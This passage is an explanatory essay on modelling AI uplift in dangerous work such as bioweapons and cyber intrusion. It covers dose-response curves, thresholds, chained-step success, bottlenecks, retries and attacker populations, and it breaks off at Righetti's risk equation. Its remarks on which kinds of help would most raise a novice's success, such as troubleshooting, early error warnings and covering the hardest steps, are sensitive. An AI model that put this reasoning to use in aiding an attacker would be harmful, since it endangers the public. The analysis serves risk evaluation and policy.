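# Dose-response and threshold models of AI uplift in dangerous technical tasks

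## What is AI uplift, and what would a dose-response curve of it show?

AI uplift is the difference that help from an AI system makes to a person's or group's success at a task. AI developers, governments and safety researchers mostly use the term for dangerous technical work, such as building biological or chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. An alarming answer from a chatbot counts as uplift only if it lets the reader do something they otherwise couldn't, or succeed at it more often.

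Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use, usually the internet without AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, count as uplift only what a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) adds to search engines, open documents and ordinary software. Early sceptics about AI and biological weapons also used this baseline, arguing that a chatbot adds little because a search engine already offers the same facts. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, replies that getting all the information put together on request is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Both sides accept web search as the baseline but disagree about how much AI adds to it.

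Evaluators can also compare a new model with the models already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says this comparison has some value, but warns that it could let risk grow without anyone objecting. Suppose the first of ten releases raises the success rate of novices (people with little or no training in the field) three percentage points above their rate with web search, and each later release adds another three points. Each release would be only a small step up from the one before, but the tenth would put novices thirty points above their rate with web search.

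Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI; the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the word with bad actors and real-world harm in mind; and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

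### Why the shape matters

Pharmacologists and toxicologists draw dose-response curves to show how the effect of a drug or poison changes with the amount. A dose-response curve for AI uplift would show how success at a dangerous task changes as the amount of AI help increases.

If the response to AI help is proportional, equal increases in help produce roughly equal increases in success. Each of five successive models might add four percentage points to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, and anyone who had measured the first three could forecast the fourth and fifth. But there may instead be a response threshold, a level of help below which success hardly changes and above which it rises steeply. The first four models might then add almost nothing and the fifth forty points, so results from the first four would be poor evidence about the fifth.

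Some proposals already assume a linear response. Human trials take months and new models arrive faster than that, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression that multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast passes a set level. In this kind of regression, each extra point on a given benchmark changes the forecast by the same amount. If analysts fit it to models that all lie below a response threshold, it will extend the trend among those models past the threshold, and only the spot checks could reveal the mistake.

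### Four doses and four responses

A dose-response curve for a drug shows the dose in milligrams on the horizontal axis. The dose of AI help can be measured in at least four ways: whether people have access to a model, how capable the model is, how much they use a given model, and how many steps of a task it helps with. The response can be a test score, completion of one step, completion of the whole task, or expected harm (the sum of each bad outcome's probability times its damage). Combining these four doses and four responses gives sixteen possible graphs, and the table has an invented example of each.

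| Dose | Score | One step completed | Whole task completed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access or none | Marks for a written plan, with and without a chatbot | Share of people who get one laboratory step right, with and without | Share who finish the whole procedure, with and without | Forecast yearly losses if a developer releases a model or withholds it |
| A stronger model | Marks with each of three successive models | Share who get past one security barrier with each model | Share who finish a simulated intrusion with each model | Forecast losses as each model replaces the last |
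| More use | Marks after one, five and twenty hours with the same model | Share who get the step right after the same hours | Share who finish with a small or a large allowance of queries | Forecast losses as falling prices let attackers use a model more |
| More steps helped | Marks when the model may help with one section, or two, or all | Success at the last step when the model also helped with earlier ones | Share who finish when the model may help with one step, five, or all | Forecast losses if safeguards block help at some steps only |

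The simplest comparison of doses is between access to a model and no access. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which participants attempted a common but complex laboratory procedure with either the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The pilot was too small for a statistically significant result. Vaccaro and colleagues list several finer ways to vary the dose: training users to work with the model, scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools or a workflow), more computing time per answer, training the model further on a specialty, and repeated sessions in which users learn.

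The sixteen curves need not look alike. Better help might steadily raise scores for a written plan while nobody finishes the work, because everyone fails at the same step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, and recommends separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

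Expected harm behaves most oddly of all, since it depends on how many people try as well as on how often they succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models cyber attackers in tiers of skill and asks under what release conditions a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would stay below a benchmark of one billion dollars in harm. In the lower tiers, the modellers assume that AI brings more attempts and a higher success rate. In the two highest, they assume that it draws in less skilled people, most of whom fail, so the extra attempts succeed less often than those of the established attackers. Take invented numbers: 100 attempts at a 10% success rate give 10 break-ins. Add 100 attempts at 2% and there are 12 break-ins, while the overall success rate has dropped to 6%. A graph of success against AI help would slope down and a graph of harm would slope up. (The rates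 in that study are modelling assumptions, too, and nobody has observed them.)

### The shapes, and an equation for them

On a linear curve, each added unit of help raises success by the same amount. An accelerating curve starts shallow and steepens. An S-shaped curve starts the same way, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. A step is the extreme case of an S-shaped curve, with no change up to some dose and the full effect beyond it. A saturating curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens, which would happen if novices gained a lot from a mediocre chatbot and little more from an excellent one.

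These shapes can be hard to tell apart because any study covers a limited range of doses. An S-shaped curve looks like it is accelerating at the bottom, linear in the middle, and levelling off at the top.

One equation produces most of them. Archibald Hill derived it from observations of oxygen binding to haemoglobin in 1910, according to *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research*, and pharmacologists still fit it to drug data. With a term for the baseline, it reads:

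$$R = R_0 + \frac{E_{max} \cdot D^h}{EC_{50}^h + D^h}$$

- $R$ is the response, for example the share of people who complete a task.
- $R_0$ is the response with no dose at all, which here means success at baseline.
- $D$ is the dose.
- $E_{max}$ is the largest increase over $R_0$ that any dose can bring, so the ceiling is $R_0 + E_{max}$.
- $EC_{50}$ is the dose that brings half of that increase.
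- $h$, the Hill coefficient, sets how steep the curve is.

At a dose of $x$ times $EC_{50}$, the share of the maximum increase is $x^h/(1+x^h)$. At a quarter of $EC_{50}$ with $h=1$, this is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. With $h=4$, it is about 0.0039/1.0039, or 0.4%.

| Dose as a multiple of EC50 | Share of maximum increase, h = 1 | Share of maximum increase, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 5.9% |
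| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 94% |
| 4 | 80% | 99.6% |

Doubling the dose from a quarter to a half of $EC_{50}$ raises the response from 20% to 33% of its maximum on the gentle curve, and from 0.4% to 5.9% on the steep one. The next doubling adds 17 points on the gentle curve and 44 on the steep one. Someone who saw only the first two rows of the last column would be right that help had done little so far, but would badly underestimate the effect of the next doubling.

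Strictly, even the steep curve has no threshold, since any dose above zero has some effect, but at low doses the effect is too small to matter. Modellers sometimes replace this part of the curve with a true cut-off. For example, *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* approximates a Hill curve with an exponent of 4 by straight line segments and assumes a minimum effective dose, below which the drug has no effect.

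Four doses can be too few to estimate $h$ along with $EC_{50}$ and $E_{max}$. *Integrating PBPK Simulation and In Vitro Pharmacodynamics*, a study of an HIV drug's effects on the liver, fixed $EC_{50}$ in advance because data at four concentrations were not enough to estimate all three reliably. A trial that compares access to AI with no access has only two doses. Every shape described above can pass through two points, so such a trial cannot show which one is right.

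### What toxicologists mean by a threshold

In toxicology, a threshold is a dose below which an effect does not occur. The best-known dispute over thresholds concerns radiation. In *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that the severity of cataracts and similar injuries depends on the dose, and that regulators believe a threshold exists for them. For cancer, which occurs at random among exposed people, the NRC assumes the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small. This model implies that a tiny dose to a million people causes as many cancers as a dose a thousand times larger to a thousand people. If uplift worked that way, slight help to a great many would-be attackers would matter as much as strong help to a few.

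Wojcik and Zölzer (2024), in *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*, describe the curves that other researchers favour: a supralinear curve, with more risk at low doses than the straight line gives; a threshold; and hormesis, in which small doses do some good. Decades of data have not settled which curve is right, mainly because the effect of a low dose is small compared with the ordinary rate of cancer. About 20% of Americans will die of a solid cancer anyway, according to figures in the NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a proposed overhaul of its rules. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, says in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that researchers are looking for "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background".

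Detecting a small effect takes many people. If a dose adds $\delta$ to a background rate $p$, and each of two groups has $n$ people, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For $\delta$ to be twice as large as that, $n$ must be about $8p(1-p)/\delta^2$. At a background rate of 20%, detecting an effect of 20 points takes about 32 people per group, and detecting an effect of 2 points takes about 3,200. If the effect is proportional to the dose, halving the dose quadruples the number of people needed. *Radiation Exposure and Lifetime Attributable Risk of Cancer Incidence and Mortality*, a study of chest scans, gives the same inverse-square rule.

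The same calculation applies to an AI trial in which a fifth of the unaided participants succeed. But if nobody succeeds unaided, and weak AI help raises the true success rate from zero to 1%, a trial with 30 assisted participants will record no successes about 74% of the time, making a slow rise look the same as a flat line.

Low-dose data can still narrow the range. Wojcik and Zölzer cite a study of almost a million children who had CT scans, which found a significant increase in blood cancers among those who had received only 10 to 15 milligray. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer is no higher than 1 rem (for such scans, roughly 10 milligray). Below that dose, the choice of curve is partly a policy decision. The NRC said in 2021 that it uses the linear model as a basis for rules, not to assess the actual risk of low doses.

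### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The linear no-threshold model is a cautious assumption for radiation but may be a reckless one for AI. Radiation researchers know the effects of high doses and have to estimate those of low ones. A straight line is cautious there because it assumes that even small doses do harm, whereas a threshold would mean that doses below it are safe. With AI, the evidence comes from existing models, and the uplift from stronger ones has to be estimated. If uplift rises sharply past a threshold that existing models haven't reached, a straight line drawn from their results would underestimate it.

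Help also has no natural unit. A milligram is a milligram, but evaluators could measure the strength of a model by its benchmark score, its training cost or its release date, and these do not rise in step with one another. The choice can decide the shape. Plot the steep curve from the table above against the fourth power of the dose, and it becomes exactly the gentle one, since $h=4$ in the old unit is $h=1$ in the new. No experiment on the curve alone could say which unit is right. (A comparison between two named models survives this problem, because it needs only their order.)

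In a drug trial the doctor sets the dose, but chatbot users decide for themselves how much to ask and what to do with the answers. People who ask more may be the most motivated, or they may be the ones who are stuck, so a graph of success against hours of use would mix up the effect of help with the reasons for seeking it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists uneven compliance among the hazards of AI trials, along with comparison groups who secretly use AI.

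According to the same guidelines, a developer may update a model in the middle of a study. Even if it doesn't, newer models come out every few months. When the laboratory pilot with ChatGPT o1 appeared in December 2025, OpenAI had already released stronger models. An AI evaluator therefore often has to start a new dose-response curve, whereas a pharmacologist can return to the same molecule years later and add a fifth dose to the existing one.

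### Response thresholds and decision thresholds

"Threshold" can also mean a decision threshold, a capability level at which a developer or government has said it will act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the capability thresholds in AI companies' policies as allowing a company to go ahead while a model's capabilities stay below the threshold, or above it once adequate safety measures are in place. Developers and governments choose where to set a decision threshold, but people can be wrong about where a response threshold in the curve lies, or whether it exists.

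The NRC's 2026 proposal sets doses that trigger action without assuming that the risk of cancer has a threshold. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to reconsider the linear model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose, and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC answered that there is no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and it kept the linear model. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the proposal requires employers to train workers who can expect more than 100 millirem a year, monitor individual doses above 500 millirem, and use special procedures for any dose above the yearly limit of 5 rem. The agency chose 500 millirem as the point at which monitoring starts, without claiming that the risk of cancer jumps there.

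AI developers' thresholds have the same status, whatever evidence may later show about where they set them. Some are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework whose thresholds for weapons and for cyber attacks depend on "material uplift". The developer proposes to measure uplift in controlled trials but does not specify how much would be material. So when a company announces that a model has reached one of its thresholds, the announcement is evidence about the model's capability and the company's policy. It does not show whether success at the dangerous task has begun to climb steeply or has been rising at the same modest rate all along.

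## Why might small gains at each step add up to a sudden gain in the whole?

Success at a long task can climb steeply while success at each of its steps rises slowly and evenly, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and fails if any one of them fails. Let $p_i$ be the per-step success at step $i$, meaning the probability that someone who reaches the step gets it right. End-to-end success, the probability of completing every necessary step, is then

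$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If 70 out of 100 people complete the first step, and 70% of those complete the second, 49 are left. After ten steps with the same success rate, fewer than three are left.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses this multiplication to model firms and whole economies. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. In the model, a firm's output depends on the product of its workers' skill at $n$ tasks, so small differences in skill produce large differences in output. Kremer offered this as one reason rich countries produce so much more per person than poor ones.

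### Ten equal steps

The table shows a ten-step task in which every step has the same per-step success.

| Success at each step | End-to-end success | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 7.9 points |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 24.1 points |
| 1.0 | 100% | 65.1 points |

From one row to the next, the success rate at every step rises by ten percentage points. The first two increases raise end-to-end success only from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the next two raise it to 35%.

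Like the steep Hill curve, this one has no true threshold. If every $p$ rises by 1% of its value, $P$ is multiplied by $1.01^n$, which is a rise of about $n$% as long as $n$ is not too large. With ten steps, $P$ rises by about 10% of its value wherever it starts, which adds a hundredth of a percentage point if it starts at 0.1% and three and a half points if it starts at 35%. With equal steps, $\log P = n \log p$, so the rows of the table fall on a straight line with slope $n$ on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. On ordinary axes, the same rows look flat at first and then rise steeply. Scoring rules can also make a smooth improvement in the underlying ability look sudden.

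In longer tasks, the steep rise in end-to-end success starts at a higher per-step success rate and spans a narrower range. A ten-step task goes from 10% to 50% end-to-end success as per-step success rises from 79% to 93%. A fifty-step task makes the same gain as per-step success rises from 95.5% to 98.6%.

All this assumes that per-step success rises evenly, which it may not. Suppose each new model halves the failure rate at every step, so that per-step success goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, 0.94 and 0.97. End-to-end success at ten steps then rises by about 6, 21, 26 and 20 points. After the slow start, a forecaster could treat that rise as roughly proportional. The shape of a dose-response curve therefore depends both on multiplication across steps and on how hard it is to gain the last few points of reliability at each step.

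The value of $n$ also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Kremer points out that a waiter can be described as doing one task with a success rate of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) at about 0.99 each, and both descriptions give the same overall success rate. But a modeller who split the job into three and left each part at 0.97 would get 0.91 for the same waiter. Anyone who estimates end-to-end success by guessing a number of steps and a typical success rate can make this mistake, and the error grows with the number of steps.

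### Bottlenecks and ceilings

Steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose that eight of the ten steps each succeed 70% of the time and the other two only 30% of the time. End-to-end success is then $0.7^8 \times 0.3^2$, or about 0.5%. If AI raises the success rate of each of the eight easier steps to 95% but doesn't help with the two hard ones, end-to-end success rises to about 6%, more than eleven times what it was. Even perfect help with the eight easier steps would only raise it to $0.3^2$, or 9%, because the two hard steps are bottlenecks.

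AI help can therefore multiply the success rate on a task elevenfold while more than nine attempts in ten still fail. Someone worried about a large number of attempts would care about the ratio, but the 6% success rate would matter more to someone asking whether a particular novice is likely to succeed.

If later help raises the success rate on each of the two hard steps from 0.3 to 0.6, end-to-end success quadruples. It rises from 0.5% to 2% if the other eight steps have not yet improved, and from 6% to 24% if they have. The same help adds about 1.6 percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second, so a test of a single step can't show how much help with it matters to the whole task. Earlier help that improved only the easy steps, and looked unimpressive, could have made a later big jump possible.

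*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) describes a similar pattern in whole economies. Automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work on the rest, and the scarcity of that work then holds back growth. The bottleneck disappears once the task can be automated completely. In dangerous laboratory work, tacit knowledge may be one such bottleneck, because people gain it by practice and find it hard to put into words, and a chatbot supplies mostly words.

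### Second tries, and when mistakes come to light

The product formula allows only one try at each step, but people can try again. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $m$ tries succeeds is $1-(1-p)^m$. If each try has a 70% chance of success, allowing a second try raises the chance of passing the step to 91%. The retry formula also applies to repeats of the whole task, with $P$ in place of $p$.

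| Success at each step | One try | Ten tries at the whole task | Two tries at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 25% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99% | 90% |

With retries, the steep part of the curve occurs at weaker levels of help. Retries also make bottlenecks less limiting. Five tries at each of the two steps with a 30% success rate would raise the ceiling on overall success from 9% to 69%.

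But this works only if the tries are independent, and a person who misunderstands a step will probably fail it the same way all five times. If "30%" means that three people in ten know how to do the step and the other seven don't, five tries leave the success rate at 30%. Good advice about what went wrong could therefore matter more than the first set of instructions, because it changes what the person does on the next try.

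People also have to notice that they have failed, and when they notice matters a great deal. Take ten steps at 0.7 again, and suppose someone has the time and materials for 100 steps in all.

- If mistakes show only when the finished product fails, 100 steps are enough for ten complete attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 25%.
- If each mistake shows at once but spoils everything done so far, a typical attempt ends after about three steps. There is room for about 31 attempts, and the chance of success is close to 60%.
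- If each mistake shows at once and the earlier work survives, only the failed step needs repeating. Ten steps then take about 14 tries on average, and success within 100 is almost certain.

The person's skill at each step is the same in all three cases. An AI system that only warned people early that something had gone wrong could more than double end-to-end success here, without improving their first try at any step.

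In a version of the model with sequential steps, Kremer shows that late mistakes do more damage than early ones because they destroy more finished work. Firms therefore put their best workers on the last steps. His example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. Someone working alone has no other workers to assign, but could save the most careful checking, or the most AI help, for the late steps.

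### Other routes and hired help

A chain model of one route underestimates the chance of success if there are other routes. Someone who tries three independent routes, each with a 6% chance of success, has a 17% chance that at least one will work. More usefully, they may be able to choose a route that avoids their weakest step. According to *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic growth, problems at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially when inputs complement one another, but the highest levels of productivity count disproportionately in final consumption, where people can easily swap one good for another. By the same reasoning, someone with several routes to a goal depends mainly on the best one, if they can identify it.

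Outsourcing a step is another way to get around a bottleneck. If a supplier who succeeds 95% of the time takes over one of the two hard steps, the ceiling rises from 9% to 28.5%. If suppliers take over both, it rises to 90%. The change involves no AI and is bigger than any that AI help with the other eight steps could bring. Kremer argues that trade restrictions do so much damage because they prevent firms from bypassing their bottlenecks in this way. When McDonald's opened in Russia, it could not buy good enough beef locally and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production, which added steps that could go wrong. A supplier who checks customers and turns away a suspicious one has the same effect as a trade restriction, and returns the ceiling to its earlier level.

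### Steps that succeed or fail together

Kremer assumes that one worker's mistakes are independent of another's. When one person does every step, it is hard to believe that mistakes at different steps are independent, since careful people tend to be careful throughout.

Suppose half the people in a group succeed at each step of a ten-step task 90% of the time, and the other half 50% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 70%, and multiplying it across ten steps gives an estimate of 2.8% for the whole task. But 35% of the more skilled half will finish, along with 0.1% of the others, so the group's actual success rate is about 17%, or six times that estimate.

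The product formula is correct when each factor is the success rate among those who reach that step. This rate climbs towards 90% because most of the weaker people have dropped out by the later steps. The error arises when an evaluator tests each step separately on everyone, perhaps by giving participants a correctly finished version of the previous stage, and then multiplies the results as if they were independent.

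If success is perfectly correlated across steps, anyone who can do one step can do them all. The overall chance of success $P$ then equals the chance at each step $p$, and a gain of ten percentage points at each step raises $P$ by exactly ten points, however many steps there are. Strong correlation between steps can therefore turn a steep curve back into a proportional one. Anyone who argues for a hidden threshold from the length of a task also has to explain why success at one step is only weak evidence of success at the next.

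### What economists add about linked tasks

Economists have recently used models of this kind to study what happens to jobs when AI takes over some of their tasks. The usual method is to score each task by how much of it AI can do and add up the scores, which assumes a proportional response.

In Gans and Goldfarb (2026), *O-Ring Automation*, output is instead the product of the task qualities, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, shows that a worker with $h$ hours and $n$ tasks gives $h/n$ hours to each and does each with quality $a \cdot h/n$, where $a$ is the worker's productivity. If machines take over $k$ tasks, each remaining task gets $h/(n-k)$ hours and its quality rises in proportion. With five of ten tasks automated, the worker spends twice as long on each of the other five and does it twice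 as well. If the machines match the worker's earlier quality on their five tasks, output rises by a factor of $2^5$, or 32. If they do those tasks half as well as the worker did, output stays the same.

This model produces such large numbers because it puts no upper limit on quality. A probability can't exceed one, so a step that succeeds 70% of the time can't become twice as reliable. A more cautious version assumes that the person uses the time AI saves to retry any of the remaining steps that fail. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success. If AI does five of them as reliably as the person did, and the person now gets two tries at each of the others, end-to-end success rises from 2.8% to about 10%. That is nearly a fourfold gain, even though a step-by-step comparison of the AI with the person would have found no advantage.

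Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation can advance in jumps even when machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others, and a firm may have to adopt several machines together. Imas makes the related argument that a firm has much more to gain from spending, say, 10 million dollars to automate a task when that task is the last one left in a job, because only then can the firm stop paying the worker. One reader of the essay inferred from this model that such jobs would become more valuable for years and then vanish almost overnight, though no data yet support that prediction.

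Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, trace abrupt changes to a different source, the time spent checking. In their model, an AI system can do a chain of consecutive steps while a worker checks only the final output and reruns the chain until it works. If one check takes time $t$ and the steps succeed with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the expected time is $t$ divided by the product of the $q$'s. Lengthening the chain reduces the number of separate outputs to check but increases the expected number of reruns.

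Their two-step example has an easy step and a hard one, and AI quality $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability $\alpha$ and at the hard one with probability $\alpha^{11}$. Below $\alpha = 0.5$, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 14 units of a worker's time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the time falls to a little over 10 units. Above about 0.92, the firm does best to have AI do both steps in a chain, and the time falls to 4 units at $\alpha = 1$. The rise in AI quality from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves more time than the rise from 0.5 to 0.92.

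Demirer and colleagues call the points where the firm switches "reorganization thresholds". The division of work changes abruptly at these points, but the cost does not, because the old and new arrangements cost the same at the moment of switching. After that, the cost falls faster as AI quality improves, so a graph of cost against AI quality would bend at each threshold rather than drop suddenly.

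In the same model, a weak step can stop being a bottleneck. In a three-step example, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, and a worker would do that step more cheaply alone. The firm still does best by letting AI run all three steps and retry when they fail, which costs 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever of the two does it better alone. This works because each rerun adds only one more check at the end.

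The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that do not. If the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check. If the steps alternate, the firm uses no AI. Evidence from real work fits this pattern. In business processes documented by the people who carry them out, the steps that AI performs come in unbroken runs more often than expected by chance, and AI performs a smaller share of the suitable steps when they are scattered. This evidence is about which office tasks people give to AI, and it doesn't show that output starts to rise faster where the model predicts.

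Learning is a third source of steepness. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper by Philip Trammell, starts from the observation that doing one task often makes people better at related ones. If so, automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect. In Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If an AI system takes over the writing, and the programmer is half as productive at debugging code that someone else wrote, debugging fills the whole day and the AI saves no time. Automating the debugging as well would free the whole day.

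### From the firm to a person working alone

These are models of firms with employees, wages and customers. Some of their assumptions hold better than others when the models are applied to one person attempting something dangerous.

The assumption that every step must succeed fits tasks with a single pass-or-fail outcome well, but it fits less well where partial success has some value. Kremer's formula can account for partial success because it defines skill as the share of a product's full value that remains after a worker's task. Slightly flawed garments, for example, still sell at half price. An intruder who gets halfway into a company's network may likewise find something worth stealing, so for such tasks a graph of complete successes would look steeper than a graph of harm.

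Bottlenecks probably matter more to a person working alone than to a firm. In Kremer's model, firms with highly skilled workers in most positions will pay the most for a highly skilled worker in the last one, so people of similar skill end up working together. A person working alone is limited by the step they do worst, unless they can buy the result or get help. AI help that covers that step would be worth more to them than to a group that already has someone to do it.

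Much of what makes gains sudden in the models of firms doesn't apply to an individual, though. A person with a chatbot subscription pays nothing extra to use it on one more step, has no employee to dismiss when the last step is automated, and can start with whichever step is giving the most trouble. The fixed time budget in Gans and Goldfarb's model does apply to someone with a deadline or a day job, but extra hours do little for someone who lacks equipment or cannot see what they are doing wrong.

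Dangerous tasks differ most in how easily the work can be checked. Demirer and colleagues assume a worker who can recognize good output and easily ask for another attempt. This is often realistic for software, where a person can run a program to see whether it works and AI systems can carry out long runs of steps unaided. It is much less realistic for laboratory work. A chatbot can't perform physical steps, so a chain of AI-completed steps breaks whenever someone has to work by hand. Each rerun also takes days and uses up materials, and a novice may not know what a good result looks like. If these models are right about abrupt change, it should appear earlier in cyber security than in biology, and simulated networks that an attacker must cross step by step are a natural place to look for it.

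Trammell's argument about learning seems to carry over easily, since it is already about individuals. A novice who lets a chatbot do all the planning may struggle to work out what went wrong at the bench. But the chatbot might also explain its plan and leave the novice better prepared than before. Help with early steps would then raise success at later ones, and the curve would start to climb sooner. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people use the chatbot to learn or just copy its answers.

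Even if each person faces a sharp threshold, the share of a large group that succeeds at a dangerous task may rise gradually. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models workers who split their time between doing a job and supervising an AI tool, and finds that a small improvement near the threshold can change how much some workers use the tool while leaving others unaffected. The same could hold for success at a dangerous task. If people differ in skill, patience and equipment, each new AI model will carry some of them past their own thresholds but not others.

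## Whose abilities change, and how does that change the risk?

How gradually a group's success rate rises depends on how its members' individual thresholds are spread. If the amount of help people need follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of the group who succeed with help $D$ is

$$S(D) = \Phi\left(\frac{D-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

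where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations from its mean. The result is an S-shaped curve.

The effect of extra help depends on how far from success the group starts. In the table, everyone gets extra help worth half a standard deviation.

| How far the average person falls short | Share who succeed before | Share who succeed after | Gain in points | Ratio |
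|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 19 | 1.4 |

A trial in the first group would probably find no effect, while a trial in the third could find a large effect from the same help. But the first group may be much bigger. If it has 20 million members, the number who can do the task rises from 27,000 to 124,000. If the third group has 150,000 members, the number rises from 24,000 to 46,000. The help adds about four times as many capable people in the first group as in the third, even though the share of the first group who can do the task rises by only about half a percentage point.

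The steepness of the group's curve depends on $\sigma$, the spread of people's thresholds. If almost everyone lacks the same thing, they cross their thresholds at nearly the same level of help, and the curve rises abruptly. The curve rises slowly when people lack different things, because their thresholds are more spread out.

The first row of the table also assumes a bell curve. This assumption matters most in the tails, which nobody has measured for a dangerous task. With a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails, the share who succeed at three standard deviations rises from 0.43% to 1.06%, a factor of 2.5, instead of 4.6 with the bell curve.

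### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many actors with few resources pose a greater biological risk than the few actors with extensive resources. In their model, an actor must pass $N$ independent steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

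They found that if an event occurred, the likely perpetrator would be a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. To see why, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of passing each step, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 10 strong actors |
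|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

Weak actors outnumber strong ones by 1,000 to 1, but strong actors are 4.5 times as likely to pass each step. The two groups have equal expected successes when $4.5^N = 1{,}000$, where $N$ is the number of steps, which gives about 4.6 steps. AI could bring a longer task closer to this break-even point by taking over whole steps or by making weak actors better at the steps that remain. If weak actors passed each of ten steps 50% of the time instead of 20%, they would have about ten expected successes, compared with 3.5 for strong actors.

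*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that when steps are unequal, the hardest one mostly decides who can succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a newly designed agent would spread in the real world is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. Spread depends mostly on the environment, he says, so a designer can't calculate it and has to test for it, slowly and expensively, after every change to the design. AI wouldn't help much because the designer lacks data from the outside world, not computing power or understanding. The need for this testing rules out individuals and very small groups. States mostly have easier ways to make war, which leaves ideologically motivated organizations with enough members to pay for the testing.

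Montague is replying to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as saying that weak actors pose most of the danger. Their abstract supports that reading only for short chains. He bases his estimate of the difficulty on principle rather than measurements, and it applies to new agents. He sets known agents aside as less dangerous because doctors and governments already understand them. If he is right about new agents, AI could improve every other step while barely changing the risk from individuals. For known agents, the step he considers decisive is largely absent.

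### From capable people to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, deals mainly with known viruses. Writing for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, he wanted to convert the result of an AI capability test into a yearly risk. His scenario is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, started deliberately by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organization. The model multiplies six parameters for each of three groups and adds up the results:

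$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \sum_{\text{groups}} A \cdot L \cdot O \cdot R \cdot E \cdot D$$

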